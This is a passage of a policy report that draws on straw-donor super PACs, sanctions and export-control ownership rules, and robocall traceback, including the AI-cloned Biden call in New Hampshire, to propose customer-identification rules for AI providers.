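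On 4 June the company gave the committee $350,000, and two days later the committee spent exactly that sum on advertising in a Democratic primary. On 26 June the company gave another $120,000 and the committee spent $135,000. The company gave a total of $470,000, about 96 per cent of what the committee raised. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that the company was a straw donor, because a ten-week-old company with no visible activity could hardly have raised so much unless somebody gave it the money to donate.

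That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A new nonprofit can lawfully raise a large sum from one rich supporter and then decide to spend it on an election. The allegation depends on whether the supporter gave the money to fund that contribution. The evidence would be in the company's bank records and emails, which an investigator could demand but a voter or journalist could not.

### Lead Left and the hidden payees

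Campaign reports must also list the people and businesses that a committee pays. Lead Left PAC, which registered in late April 2026, presented itself as a left-wing group and advertised in Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas. Nearly all of its reported advertising payments went to Piruzi LLC, and the rest went to OTG Media LLC, formed in Virginia on 29 April. WyoFile traced Piruzi to a Wyoming filing of 10 April, and Wyoming does not require an LLC to disclose its owners or managers.

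In a complaint on 14 May, the Campaign Legal Center said these companies were almost certainly not the real suppliers (*Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Lead Left did not immediately respond to a request for comment from NOTUS, and WyoFile's message to the email address in Lead Left's FEC filings bounced.

Lead Left's donors became public in June, after all three votes. Wright and Svitek, in *Conservatives spent heavily in key Democratic primaries, filings show*, report that Lead Left received more than $3 million from Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican group. That group's spokesperson defended the tactic as a fair response to a decade of Democratic meddling in Republican primaries, and Wright and Svitek give examples from both parties. But the disclosure still did not identify the people who supplied the money. Conservative Americans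 PAC got all its money in this election cycle from the American Prosperity Alliance, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Popular Information's *The money behind a network of sham “progressive” super PACs*.

Before the filings came out, Popular Information had used suppliers, staff and addresses to connect Lead Left and two similar committees to Republican organisations. Of about 48,500 committees that had filed with the FEC since 2016, only two others shared Lead Left's address, a rented mailbox, and both had links to the same Republican compliance firm. The filings then confirmed the connection, which rarely happens when someone infers common control from such details.

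Two super PACs backed by the AI industry face a similar complaint about payees. Think Big and American Mission belong to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict regulation of AI. Its funders include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and executives at OpenAI and Palantir. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* gives these figures:

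| Super PAC | Main payee | Amount | Share of reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Over $6.4 million | 96.8% |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Over $4.1 million | 94.4% |

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that Lantern and Summit Ridge were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and that both list mail centres as their official locations. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two companies conceal the firms that did the work, perhaps because those firms did not want the public to know about it. A new company can lawfully act as a general contractor and hire others, so the case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did anything besides pass money along. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint.

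This case is useful to someone drafting a rule because the donors are known, so a rule that identified only the source of the money would reveal nothing wrong. But the company that opens an account with an AI provider to produce an advertisement may well be a payee or the payee's subcontractor, and its name need not appear in any campaign report.

### How a company can finish before the report is due

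Committees must report large ad purchases within 24 or 48 hours, but they can take far longer to name their donors. A committee that reports quarterly must file an extra report 12 days before an election in which it spends money, covering everything up to the 20th day before the election. A committee that reports monthly does not have to file this extra report.

| Step | Kentucky 4th PAC | Mile High Accountability Project | Lead Left PAC |
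|---|---|---|---|
| Company formed | 13 March (donor) | 24 March (donor) | 10 and 29 April (payees) |
| Committee registered | 16 March | 29 April | Late April |
| Money received | 1 April to 18 May | 4 and 26 June | May |
| Advertising reported | 1 April to 14 May | 6 and 26 June | From 7 May |
| First report of donors due | 7 May | 18 June | June |
| That report filed | 3 June | 26 June | June |
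| Vote | 19 May | 30 June | 12, 19 and 26 May |
| Complaint about the companies | 9 June | 17 August | 14 May |
| FEC decision by 7 December | None | None | None |

Tamarack Aspen was 67 days old when Kentucky voted. The committee it had funded was out of money 22 days after the vote, which was the day after the complaint about Tamarack Aspen. Even a prompt investigation would probably have found an empty account.

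Filing on time would have given voters only limited information. Kentucky 4th PAC's report covered donations only up to 29 April, and Tamarack Aspen gave $3.2 million, nearly half its total, after that. A report filed on 7 May would have disclosed the earlier donations, but voters would have learned only that they came from a company with a mailbox in Dallas.

In Colorado, the report came out four days before the vote, after the Campaign Legal Center complained that it was missing. Voters could then see that U.S. Accountability Project had paid for most of the advertising. They still learned little about who had supplied the money, because the form requires the donor's name and the donor was a company.

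The treasurer of Kentucky 4th PAC had previously run a similar operation, Progressive Century Project. It registered on 15 October 2024, just late enough to avoid a quarterly report, and spent almost $590,000 on Senate races within two weeks. A month after the election, it disclosed its only donor, a Delaware LLC formed in August 2024. The Campaign Legal Center objects to such "pop-up" super PACs but acknowledges that the law does not currently prohibit a committee from timing its work around the deadlines.

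### A regulator without enough members

The FEC needs a quorum of four commissioners to open investigations, approve penalties or issue rules. It had one for the first four months of 2025, but in a court notice of April 2026 the FEC (2026) stated that it had been without a quorum since 1 May 2025 and could not even authorise its lawyers to defend the case. By late 2025 only two commissioners remained, both Democrats.

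Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December 2026 that the Senate was likely to confirm two Republicans that evening. The FEC would then have four members, two from each party. Since it takes four votes to investigate, any one member could still block a case. More than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and roughly a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

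Without a quorum, the FEC's staff kept publishing reports and flagging errors, and the law stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Justice Department can still prosecute. The Act also lets a complainant sue the FEC if it takes no action for 120 days. If the court finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still does nothing, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. This remedy is slow, but drafters should consider something like it, because a rule enforced by one agency has little effect while that agency cannot act. A duty to refuse service is sturdier, because a provider that must not open an account without certain facts can comply whether or not the regulator has enough members.

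### The case for the donors

Brad Smith, a former FEC commissioner, defended the 2012 donors, saying they had openly admitted what they did and had relied on a fair reading of earlier decisions. The FEC had for years treated money in a corporation's account as the corporation's own, and had rejected a rule that would attribute a corporate LLC's gifts to its owners. On this view, punishing people under a new interpretation would have been unfair, especially when they were exercising a right to speak. The Republican commissioners added that this right would be "hollow" if every small company that gave money was suspected of being a straw donor.

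The argument that defendants lacked fair notice is strong in the first cases but weak after that. Anyone who formed a company in 2026 solely to pass on a contribution had ten years' warning, although the 2024 statement left the position of some LLCs less clear. A drafter can avoid the problem by including examples in the rule, such as a newly formed company that does nothing but pay for somebody else's account.

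Conard's fear for his family has some basis, since donors to controversial causes do receive threats. The Supreme Court recognised in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that exposure can deter people from joining a group, and it stopped the state from obtaining the civil rights organisation's membership list. But the Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, reasoning that voters can judge a message better if they know who paid for it.

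Exempting threatened donors from disclosure is a better answer to threats than allowing shells. In 1982 the Supreme Court excused the Socialist Workers Party from naming its contributors after the party produced evidence of harassment. Such an exemption protects people who can show a real danger, while a shell is available to anyone who can pay the registration fee, including foreign donors, who are barred from contributing.

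The objection is weaker for AI accounts in one respect, because an access provider's customer records don't have to be public, whereas an angry stranger can read campaign reports.

### What carries over to AI accounts

The part of the straw-donor ban most worth borrowing is its focus on whose money is being spent. The A7 case suggests that a provider should ask whether a customer is buying for itself. The provider could also require the customer to name anyone else whose money it is spending. Larkmoor's nominee would probably lie, but that would be a specific false statement, which a payment from Dunn's bank account would contradict. This approach is limited when the provider accepts untraceable payment, such as Dunn's prepaid card, because the provider then learns nothing about the source.

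The ban's rule for recipients needs changing before anyone applies it to AI providers. A committee breaks the law only if it accepts a straw donation "knowingly", and in the 2026 cases the Campaign Legal Center alleges that the committees were part of the scheme. An AI provider usually has no prior relationship with its customer and has less to gain from the deception. Because it will seldom know that a customer is a shell, a knowledge standard alone would let it accept payment without asking any questions. A duty to make specified inquiries before service begins would suit providers better.

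A donor who uses a shell company to influence a vote can abandon it the next day, once it has served its purpose. Some AI misuse is just as brief, such as a faked video released on the eve of an election or the AI-voiced call that reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024. A provider may see only a few hours of activity, and a check made after the first suspicious use will come too late. Customers should therefore have to identify themselves and whoever they are working for before they can imitate a real person's face or voice in political material.

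Tamarack Aspen needed only ten payments, but fraud of Dunn's kind needs a working account for weeks, then another when the first one closes. The provider can compare each new account's requests and payments with those of the last. A provider that misses Larkmoor on the first day may still catch it on the tenth, and can stop the calls without waiting for four commissioners to agree.

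## Treating companies under common ownership as one: sanctions and export controls

When an AI provider closes Larkmoor's account, nothing on paper connects the ban to Dunn's second company. Officials who enforce sanctions and export controls have faced this problem for decades, because both systems rely on lists of names. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned people and organisations. Americans must freeze, or "block", the property of those on the list and may not do business with them. The Commerce Department's Entity List, created in 1997, restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names.

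Suppliers can easily check a name against a list, but a listed party can trade through an unlisted company. Before September 2025, an Entity List entry covered the listed company and any branch in the same country that was not a separate legal entity. A separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying until Commerce listed it too. Commerce said in the Federal Register (2025) that this approach could encourage listed companies to create new foreign companies, and that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had often had to list affiliates one at a time.

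Commerce listed Inspur Group, a Chinese technology conglomerate, in March 2023. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions-screening tools, found tender documents showing that in the summer of 2024 one of Inspur's subsidiaries was still receiving advanced chipmaking equipment from Western companies, including firms in California, Germany and the United Kingdom. The subsidiary was not yet listed itself, so its parent's listing did not automatically make these sales unlawful.

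### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons own it "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more", even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. "In the aggregate" means that the stakes of different blocked persons are added together, so two of them with 25 per cent each are enough.

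OFAC counts shares held through an intermediate company as "indirectly" owned by blocked persons only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. It then counts all of those shares, rather than multiplying the percentages along the chain as one would to calculate a share of the profits.

In these three ownership charts, X is the only blocked person.

| Ownership chart | X's share of the final company's profits | Stake that counts under the rule | Is the final company blocked? |
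|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 50% × 50% = 25% | A's 50% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B, and A owns 40% of B | (50% × 40%) + 10% = 30% | 40% + 10% = 50% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own 50% of C | (25% × 50%) + (25% × 50%) = 25% | None | No |

X has a 25 per cent interest in the final company in both the first and third charts, but the rule blocks that company only in the first. There, X owns half of A, so A is blocked and its whole stake in B counts towards blocking B. In the third chart, X owns too little of A or B for either to be blocked, so their stakes in C do not count towards blocking C.

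This can produce odd results. If B in the first chart owned half of another company, which owned half of a fourth, the fourth would be blocked even though X's interest in it was only 6.25 per cent. Yet X could own 49 per cent of a company with a hundred wholly owned subsidiaries, and none of them would be blocked. The method makes more sense as a rough measure of influence than of wealth. Someone who owns half of A can usually stop A from acting against their wishes, including when A votes its shares in B.

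### Selling down to 49 per cent

If X sells one per cent of A in the first chart, A and B both fall outside the rule. X still receives almost half of A's profits, and may still run A if friends hold the other shares. Property that Americans have already frozen stays frozen after the sale unless OFAC permits its release. If the buyer is X's nominee, X still owns 50 per cent, and the rule still covers both companies. But a supplier that sees only the share register cannot tell a real sale from a sham.

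A listed person may also stay off the share register altogether. Russia Matters describes how Russia's president approved a newly created company, rather than the investor Siegfried Wolf, as the buyer of a Russian business of the German parts maker Schaeffler. *Der Spiegel* described the company's manager as Wolf's alleged personal assistant, and one director came from the legal team of the industrial group Russian Machines. Within weeks, the new owner announced plans to resume supplying Schaeffler parts to the carmaker GAZ, a connection that sanctions were meant to cut.

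OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked person partly owns or controls by other means, and warns that it may list them later. Its general rule covers only ownership, although its 2014 guidance notes that some programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan, also covered control. An ownership test is easier to apply, because a supplier can usually work out the percentages from documents, whereas control is a matter of judgement.

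British sanctions law considers control as well as ownership. It covers a company if a listed person owns more than half of it, can appoint most of its board, or could reasonably be expected to get their way in running it. That would probably cover X, with 49 per cent and cooperative friends. But judges disagree about how far control extends, so a supplier's sales staff can hardly be expected to decide. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London remarked that President Putin could be deemed to control everything in Russia, and a High Court judge soon took a narrower view.

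A rule can use both tests. It could require the provider to refuse an account when ownership is half or more, and to ask questions before opening one when there are signs of control, such as shared directors.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade deal with China

Commerce tried a similar approach in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended export restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more by parties on the Entity List, on a list of military end users, or under certain OFAC sanctions. As with the Treasury's rule, ownership could be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed parties counted together. A large minority stake or overlapping boards did not trigger the restrictions, but exporters had to treat them as warning signs.

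In the rule's example, one listed company owns 35 per cent of an unlisted company and another owns 15 per cent. The rule covers the unlisted company and applies the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, points out that this goes further than the Treasury's rule, which generally adds together stakes only when the owners are under the same type of sanctions. A company owned 45 per cent by a listed military end user and 10 per cent by an Entity List company would face the Entity List restrictions because of the smaller owner.

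Exporters were strictly liable, so an exporter that shipped to a covered company without a licence broke the rule even if it did not know who owned the company, although its ignorance could reduce the penalty. An exporter that knew a listed party owned part of a customer but did not know how much had to find out, obtain a licence or qualify for an exception before shipping. Concealing the size of a stake would therefore have delayed the sale. An access provider could apply the same principle by refusing high-risk services until a customer explains a known but unclear link to a banned party.

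Kharon notes that the rule did not cover American companies, companies that a listed party controlled without owning half, or the unlisted parents of listed companies.

The rule was in force for only six weeks, and a temporary licence allowed some of the trade it would otherwise have restricted. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced a one-year pause as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, for the same period. The pause began on 10 November. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it covered the whole rule, including its application to affiliates of listed companies with no connection to China.

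The pause was due to end on 9 November 2026. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended its suspension of some controls on exports to the United States until 27 January 2027.

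An ownership rule has no effect on a group until one of its members is listed, and the same diplomacy affects those listings. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

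Exporters still have some duties while the rule is suspended. BIS warns in its published answers to exporters that dealing with an agent, front or shell company for a listed party would probably break the law if it enabled a transaction the listed party could not carry out itself. But applying that standard requires evidence of what the company is doing, which the ownership test was supposed to make unnecessary. A drafter who wants an ownership rule to last could put it in the statute, so that officials cannot suspend it as a bargaining concession.

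### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

Commerce also has a test for advanced AI chips that does not depend on a list. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required exporters to have a licence to send these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the company operates. The November 2026 remote-access rule applies the same test to customers of foreign data centres.

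When a Chinese group forms a subsidiary in Malaysia, the test covers it from its first day, even if no official has discovered it. The test is also much broader than a list, because it treats a toy manufacturer the same as a military laboratory. Owners may still be able to escape it by moving the group's headquarters to another country.

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This confused exporters, because the rule had absorbed part of this licence requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, stated that the earlier requirement still applied. It does not specify what percentage of ownership makes an owner a parent. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to investigate customers' ultimate beneficial owners, which goes further than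 looking up an address.

In the meantime, some Chinese AI companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a *South China Morning Post* report in which one source estimated the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but the true number is unknown. Tom's Hardware describes the purchases as legal until the guidance appeared, but BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed. If BIS is right, sellers may have known who owned their customers but misunderstood the law. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, at least for now.

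### How trade moved after the sanctions on Russia

The best statistics on evasion come from the sanctions imposed on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Exports to Russia from countries such as Kazakhstan and Turkey rose sharply, but this alone does not prove evasion, because suppliers from other countries lawfully replace Western suppliers that leave a market.

Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, tried to distinguish sanctions evasion from ordinary trade that replaced Western suppliers, using trade records from 122 countries for 2021 to 2023. They compared exports before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, from countries friendly to Russia and neutral ones, and to Russia and everywhere else, all at once. Neutral countries could also replace Western suppliers, so any extra increase in exports to Russia from friendly countries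 is suspicious.

For 44 types of goods with military uses, the probability of exporting a given product to Russia rose 19.8 percentage points more for friendly countries than for neutral ones, compared with 12.3 points more for all other goods. Western countries also became about 4.5 points more likely to send the goods with military uses to friendly countries than to neutral ones. These results suggest that Western goods were passing through friendly countries to Russia.

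These figures show whether any trade took place, not how much. The study also found an extra rise in re-exports, goods that a country imports and sends on without substantial change, of 13.5 points in 2022 but only 1.7 in 2023. Better enforcement may explain the lower 2023 figure, or traders may have stopped declaring goods as re-exports. Only three friendly countries, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, reported these data.

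*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) used monthly export records up to December 2022 and found that EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose about 30 per cent more than exports of other goods. The increase replaced only about a tenth of the direct trade in sanctioned goods that Russia had lost, although the proportion was high for more than 200 types of product. New supply routes, including those from China and Turkey, took about two to four months to emerge. Some goods declared for Central Asia may have disappeared on the way through Russia.

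Neither study can identify the companies involved. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by using records of individual shipments from neutral countries. Firms headquartered in sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned products to Russia, but local firms in the neutral countries increased theirs. So a parent company can spread compliance to its foreign subsidiaries, but some of the trade moves to firms without such a parent.

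*Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, identifies 55 Hong Kong companies that sent sanctioned goods worth at least $55 million to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 38 per cent had been formed since the invasion of Ukraine. Seventeen of the 55 were already under sanctions, but most of those formed in 2023 and 2024 were not. Registration in Hong Kong can take less than 48 hours, so people can form companies much faster than governments can sanction them.

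The 38 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary Hong Kong exporters are equally new. It also means that most of the companies existed before the invasion, so an access provider that treated only new companies as suspicious would have missed them.

### Front companies that buy AI chips

In two American prosecutions, buyers allegedly avoided the chip controls without using a subsidiary of any listed company. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the group bought the chips through Janford Realtor LLC, a Tampa company that two of the defendants owned and that never dealt in property. According to the indictment, about 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025.

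Three months earlier, prosecutors in California had charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company formed shortly after the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in October 2022. The complaint alleges that ALX sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China.

None of the American ownership tests would have flagged either company on the facts alleged. Both companies were American, neither had a parent company in China, and the people who ran them were not on any list. The best clues were an estate agent that wanted data-centre chips and payments from companies that were not the stated customers. A provider would find these by checking a customer's purpose and source of money, and the same checks might expose one of A7's sub-agents.

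### Anthropic's ownership bar

Anthropic has used a similar ownership test to restrict access to its AI models. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 4 September 2025) explained that companies from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, such as China, were still gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from such a country, wherever it operates, including those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

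Anthropic argues that the authorities in these countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also fears that customers could use the output of its models to train competing ones, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could be affected. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

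Anthropic's percentage test requires ownership of more than half, so a joint venture owned exactly half by a Chinese company does not meet it, though it may still fall under the broader wording about control. The announcement also does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of a customer. Under the Treasury's method the Singapore company's whole 60 per cent counts, but multiplying the stakes gives only 36 per cent. The percentage test does not cover a customer owned directly by a Chinese citizen, because it counts only ownership by companies.

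| Test | Whom it starts from | Ownership that counts | Exactly half-owned joint venture | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Sanctioned persons | 50% or more at each level | Covered | In force |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Parties on the Entity List and certain other lists | 50% or more at each level; foreign companies only | Covered | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
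| Ultimate-parent test for AI chips | Companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Being the ultimate parent; guidance gives no percentage | Unclear | In force |
| Anthropic's bar | Companies with headquarters in unsupported regions | More than 50%, or ownership that gives control | Possibly, if the ownership gives control | Company policy |

The announcement doesn't describe a procedure for checking who owns a customer. The ban gives Anthropic a reason to close an account once it discovers a prohibited owner, and it may deter large companies that have lawyers and reputations to protect, but a customer that lies about its owners could still open an account.

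A provider that bans customers for misuse could borrow the ownership rule, but it would have to start with the owner. Under the Treasury's and Commerce's rules, restrictions on an owner extend to the companies it owns, but restrictions on a company do not extend to its owner or to the owner's other companies. Banning only Larkmoor would therefore not affect Dunn's second company, because Larkmoor does not own it. To reach that company, the provider has to ban the person behind Larkmoor and every company that person owns or controls. If it knows only about the acquaintance, it can still refuse other companies in the acquaintance's name.

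### The cost of finding out who owns a company

Commerce expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year. At its estimate of 29.4 minutes per form, all exporters together would spend about 120 hours a year on them. This excludes researching customers' ownership, which probably takes longer. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* reports industry warnings that such a rule could cover thousands of additional subsidiaries. If so, many suppliers may have stopped selling to doubtful customers instead of applying for a licence.

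The government's free screening list would not have named these subsidiaries. Commerce acknowledged that ownership information can be hard to find, especially for privately held companies, and pointed exporters to commercial screening services. These services can combine registers from many countries, but they cannot find an owner whom no source names. Some governments also make the information harder to obtain. In September 2022, Russia let companies at risk of sanctions restrict public access to their financial disclosures.

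An exporter of chipmaking machines can afford to spend weeks investigating each buyer. An AI provider may have many business customers who each spend a few dollars a month, and an ownership search could easily cost more than the account earns. Under strict liability, such a provider would probably refuse anyone with a complicated ownership chart, including many ordinary foreign companies.

A more workable rule would require business customers who want high-risk services to declare every owner above a set percentage and anyone else who controls the company. The provider would check the declaration against official registers and a free government list of known affiliates. If it made these checks and had no reason to doubt the answers, it would not be liable for missing a well-hidden owner. Some shells would still get through, but honest small providers could comply.

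Lawful companies also need a way to challenge a mistake. The Affiliates Rule let an affected subsidiary ask for an exemption, and Commerce expected about 35 such requests a year. The committee that decides can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to grant an exemption, because that means removing or changing an entry. One department can therefore keep a harmless joint venture under restrictions. A rule for AI access could instead let a majority grant exemptions and require a decision within perhaps 30 days, since a small business that relies on a model may not survive a long wait.

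## Tracing calls and cutting off carriers: robocall enforcement

Under sanctions and export rules, a supplier should find out who owns a customer before selling to it. Telephone regulators often start later, after an unidentified caller has made a harmful call. Since 2019 they have built a system for tracing calls to the company that let them onto the network and disconnecting that company. Businesses sell and resell access to AI models much as they do telephone service, so robocall enforcement is probably the closest existing test of a rule that relies on gatekeepers to know their customers.

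### How a call travels

Suppose Larkmoor calls a baker in the cloned voice of her flour supplier. Dunn's dialler, a program that places thousands of calls over the internet, sends the call to an originating carrier, the first telephone company on the route. That carrier hands it to one or more intermediate carriers, and the last one delivers it to the receiving carrier, the baker's own telephone company.

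dialler → originating carrier → intermediate carriers → receiving carrier → baker

The baker sees the flour supplier's number on her screen because callers can often choose what number to display. Displaying a false one is called spoofing. To make spoofing harder, Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, which requires carriers to sign caller IDs under technical standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. Most carriers have had to do this on their internet-based networks since 30 June 2021.

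The originating carrier attaches a short digital statement to the call, giving the number displayed and how much the carrier knows about the caller's right to use it. The carrier signs the statement with a secret key, and a certificate issued under a neutral governing body confirms that the key belongs to that carrier. The receiving carrier checks the signature with a matching public key to learn who vouched for the call and whether anyone altered the statement in transit. It can then deliver the call, block it or mark it as suspicious. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) sets out three levels of assurance, called attestations.

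| Attestation | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad |

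A fraudulent call can properly receive an A attestation. If the originating carrier assigns Larkmoor a number, every fraudulent call Larkmoor makes from that number qualifies, and the carrier can "identify the customer" by naming a week-old company and its nominee. Signing makes it harder to spoof someone else's number and records which carrier vouched for the call.

Investigators find the caller through a procedure called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom and registered with the FCC, asks the receiving carrier which company handed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until a company names a customer instead of another carrier. Each company must answer within 24 hours, so a call that passed through four of them can take four days to trace even if they all meet the deadline.

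A trace can fail at several points. Older equipment that does not use internet technology may drop the signature. A foreign carrier can ignore the request, and then the trace stops at the American company that brought the call into the country. Some American carriers do not answer either. Even if every carrier answers, the trace may still end at Larkmoor.

### The Biden call in New Hampshire

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the 2024 Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any part in what followed. On Saturday 20 January 2024, three days before the New Hampshire primary, Kramer emailed a script to a street magician he knew who was familiar with AI. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the magician used AI voice generation software from ElevenLabs and sent back two recordings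 imitating Biden's voice that same morning. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

Kramer had already asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, to place a batch of calls on Sunday night. He sent the company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it which number to display on caller ID. That number belonged to the household of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading an effort to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer had found the number in the campaign finance filings of the former chair's super PAC.

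Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. The voice told voters to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voters could vote in both elections. The former chair began getting calls from puzzled strangers while out to dinner, and reported the robocalls to the state attorney general the next morning.

Spoofing changes only the number the recipient sees. The companies that carry a call keep records of who sent it to them, so these calls could be traced, although Kramer had told the magician that spoofing made them untraceable. By 31 January the Traceback Group had identified Lingo Telecom as the originating carrier for many of the calls, and Lingo had named its customer, Life Corporation. On 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life told the FCC under subpoena that Voice Broadcasting, which has the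 same owners as Life, had made the calls for Kramer. The magician did not speak publicly until 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

The calls were fairly easy to trace because the companies were American, kept records and answered subpoenas, and because Kramer had ordered the calls by email in his own name. If he had ordered them through a company like Larkmoor, Life's answer would have been less useful. A check on the AI account might not have identified him either, unless it included asking whom the customer was working for. ElevenLabs would presumably have found the magician, and the magician's payment records would have led first to Kramer's father.

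### The carrier that signed with an A

Lingo put 3,978 of the calls on the network and gave each one an A-level attestation, which made other carriers less likely to block them or warn the people receiving them. In February, Lingo told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls "inadvertently". In March, it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The document it produced was a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and had a verified link to the numbers they used.

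According to Perkins Coie, Lingo also relied on its earlier research into Life and their 16 years of doing business together. Lingo therefore knew Life quite well, but it knew nothing about Life's customer and vouched for a number it had never checked. The FCC concluded that a carrier cannot meet its duty with a general form that leaves all the checking to the customer. A drafter who lets AI resellers certify that they have checked their own buyers should expect the same kind of form and require the provider to test a sample of the answers.

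The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter on 6 February. On the same day it told every American carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without liability if Lingo didn't deal with its illegal calls within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day, because a carrier that no other carrier will connect to has no business left.

### What Kramer and the companies faced

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer confirmed receiving notice of the proposed fine but offered no defence. He later told the Associated Press that he would not pay, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025).

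State prosecutors charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year. At the trial in June 2025, he admitted arranging the calls. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and called it "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. The jury acquitted him on every count (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

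Nobody at the trial doubted who had ordered the calls, so better identification would not have changed the verdict. Juries do not give reasons, but the second argument shows a weakness in the law that drafters can fix. A law against AI impersonation should cover anyone who imitates a real person's voice to mislead, whether or not the message names that person and whatever that person's legal status in the election.

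The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call also sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. Kramer never appeared in the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not prevent these claims, because they rest on different statutes and require a lower standard of proof. It recommended $2,500 for each voter under federal telephone law and state election law, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Nobody objected, and the judge approved the recommendation in the court's *Order* (2025) that November.

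| Who | Part in the calls | Outcome |
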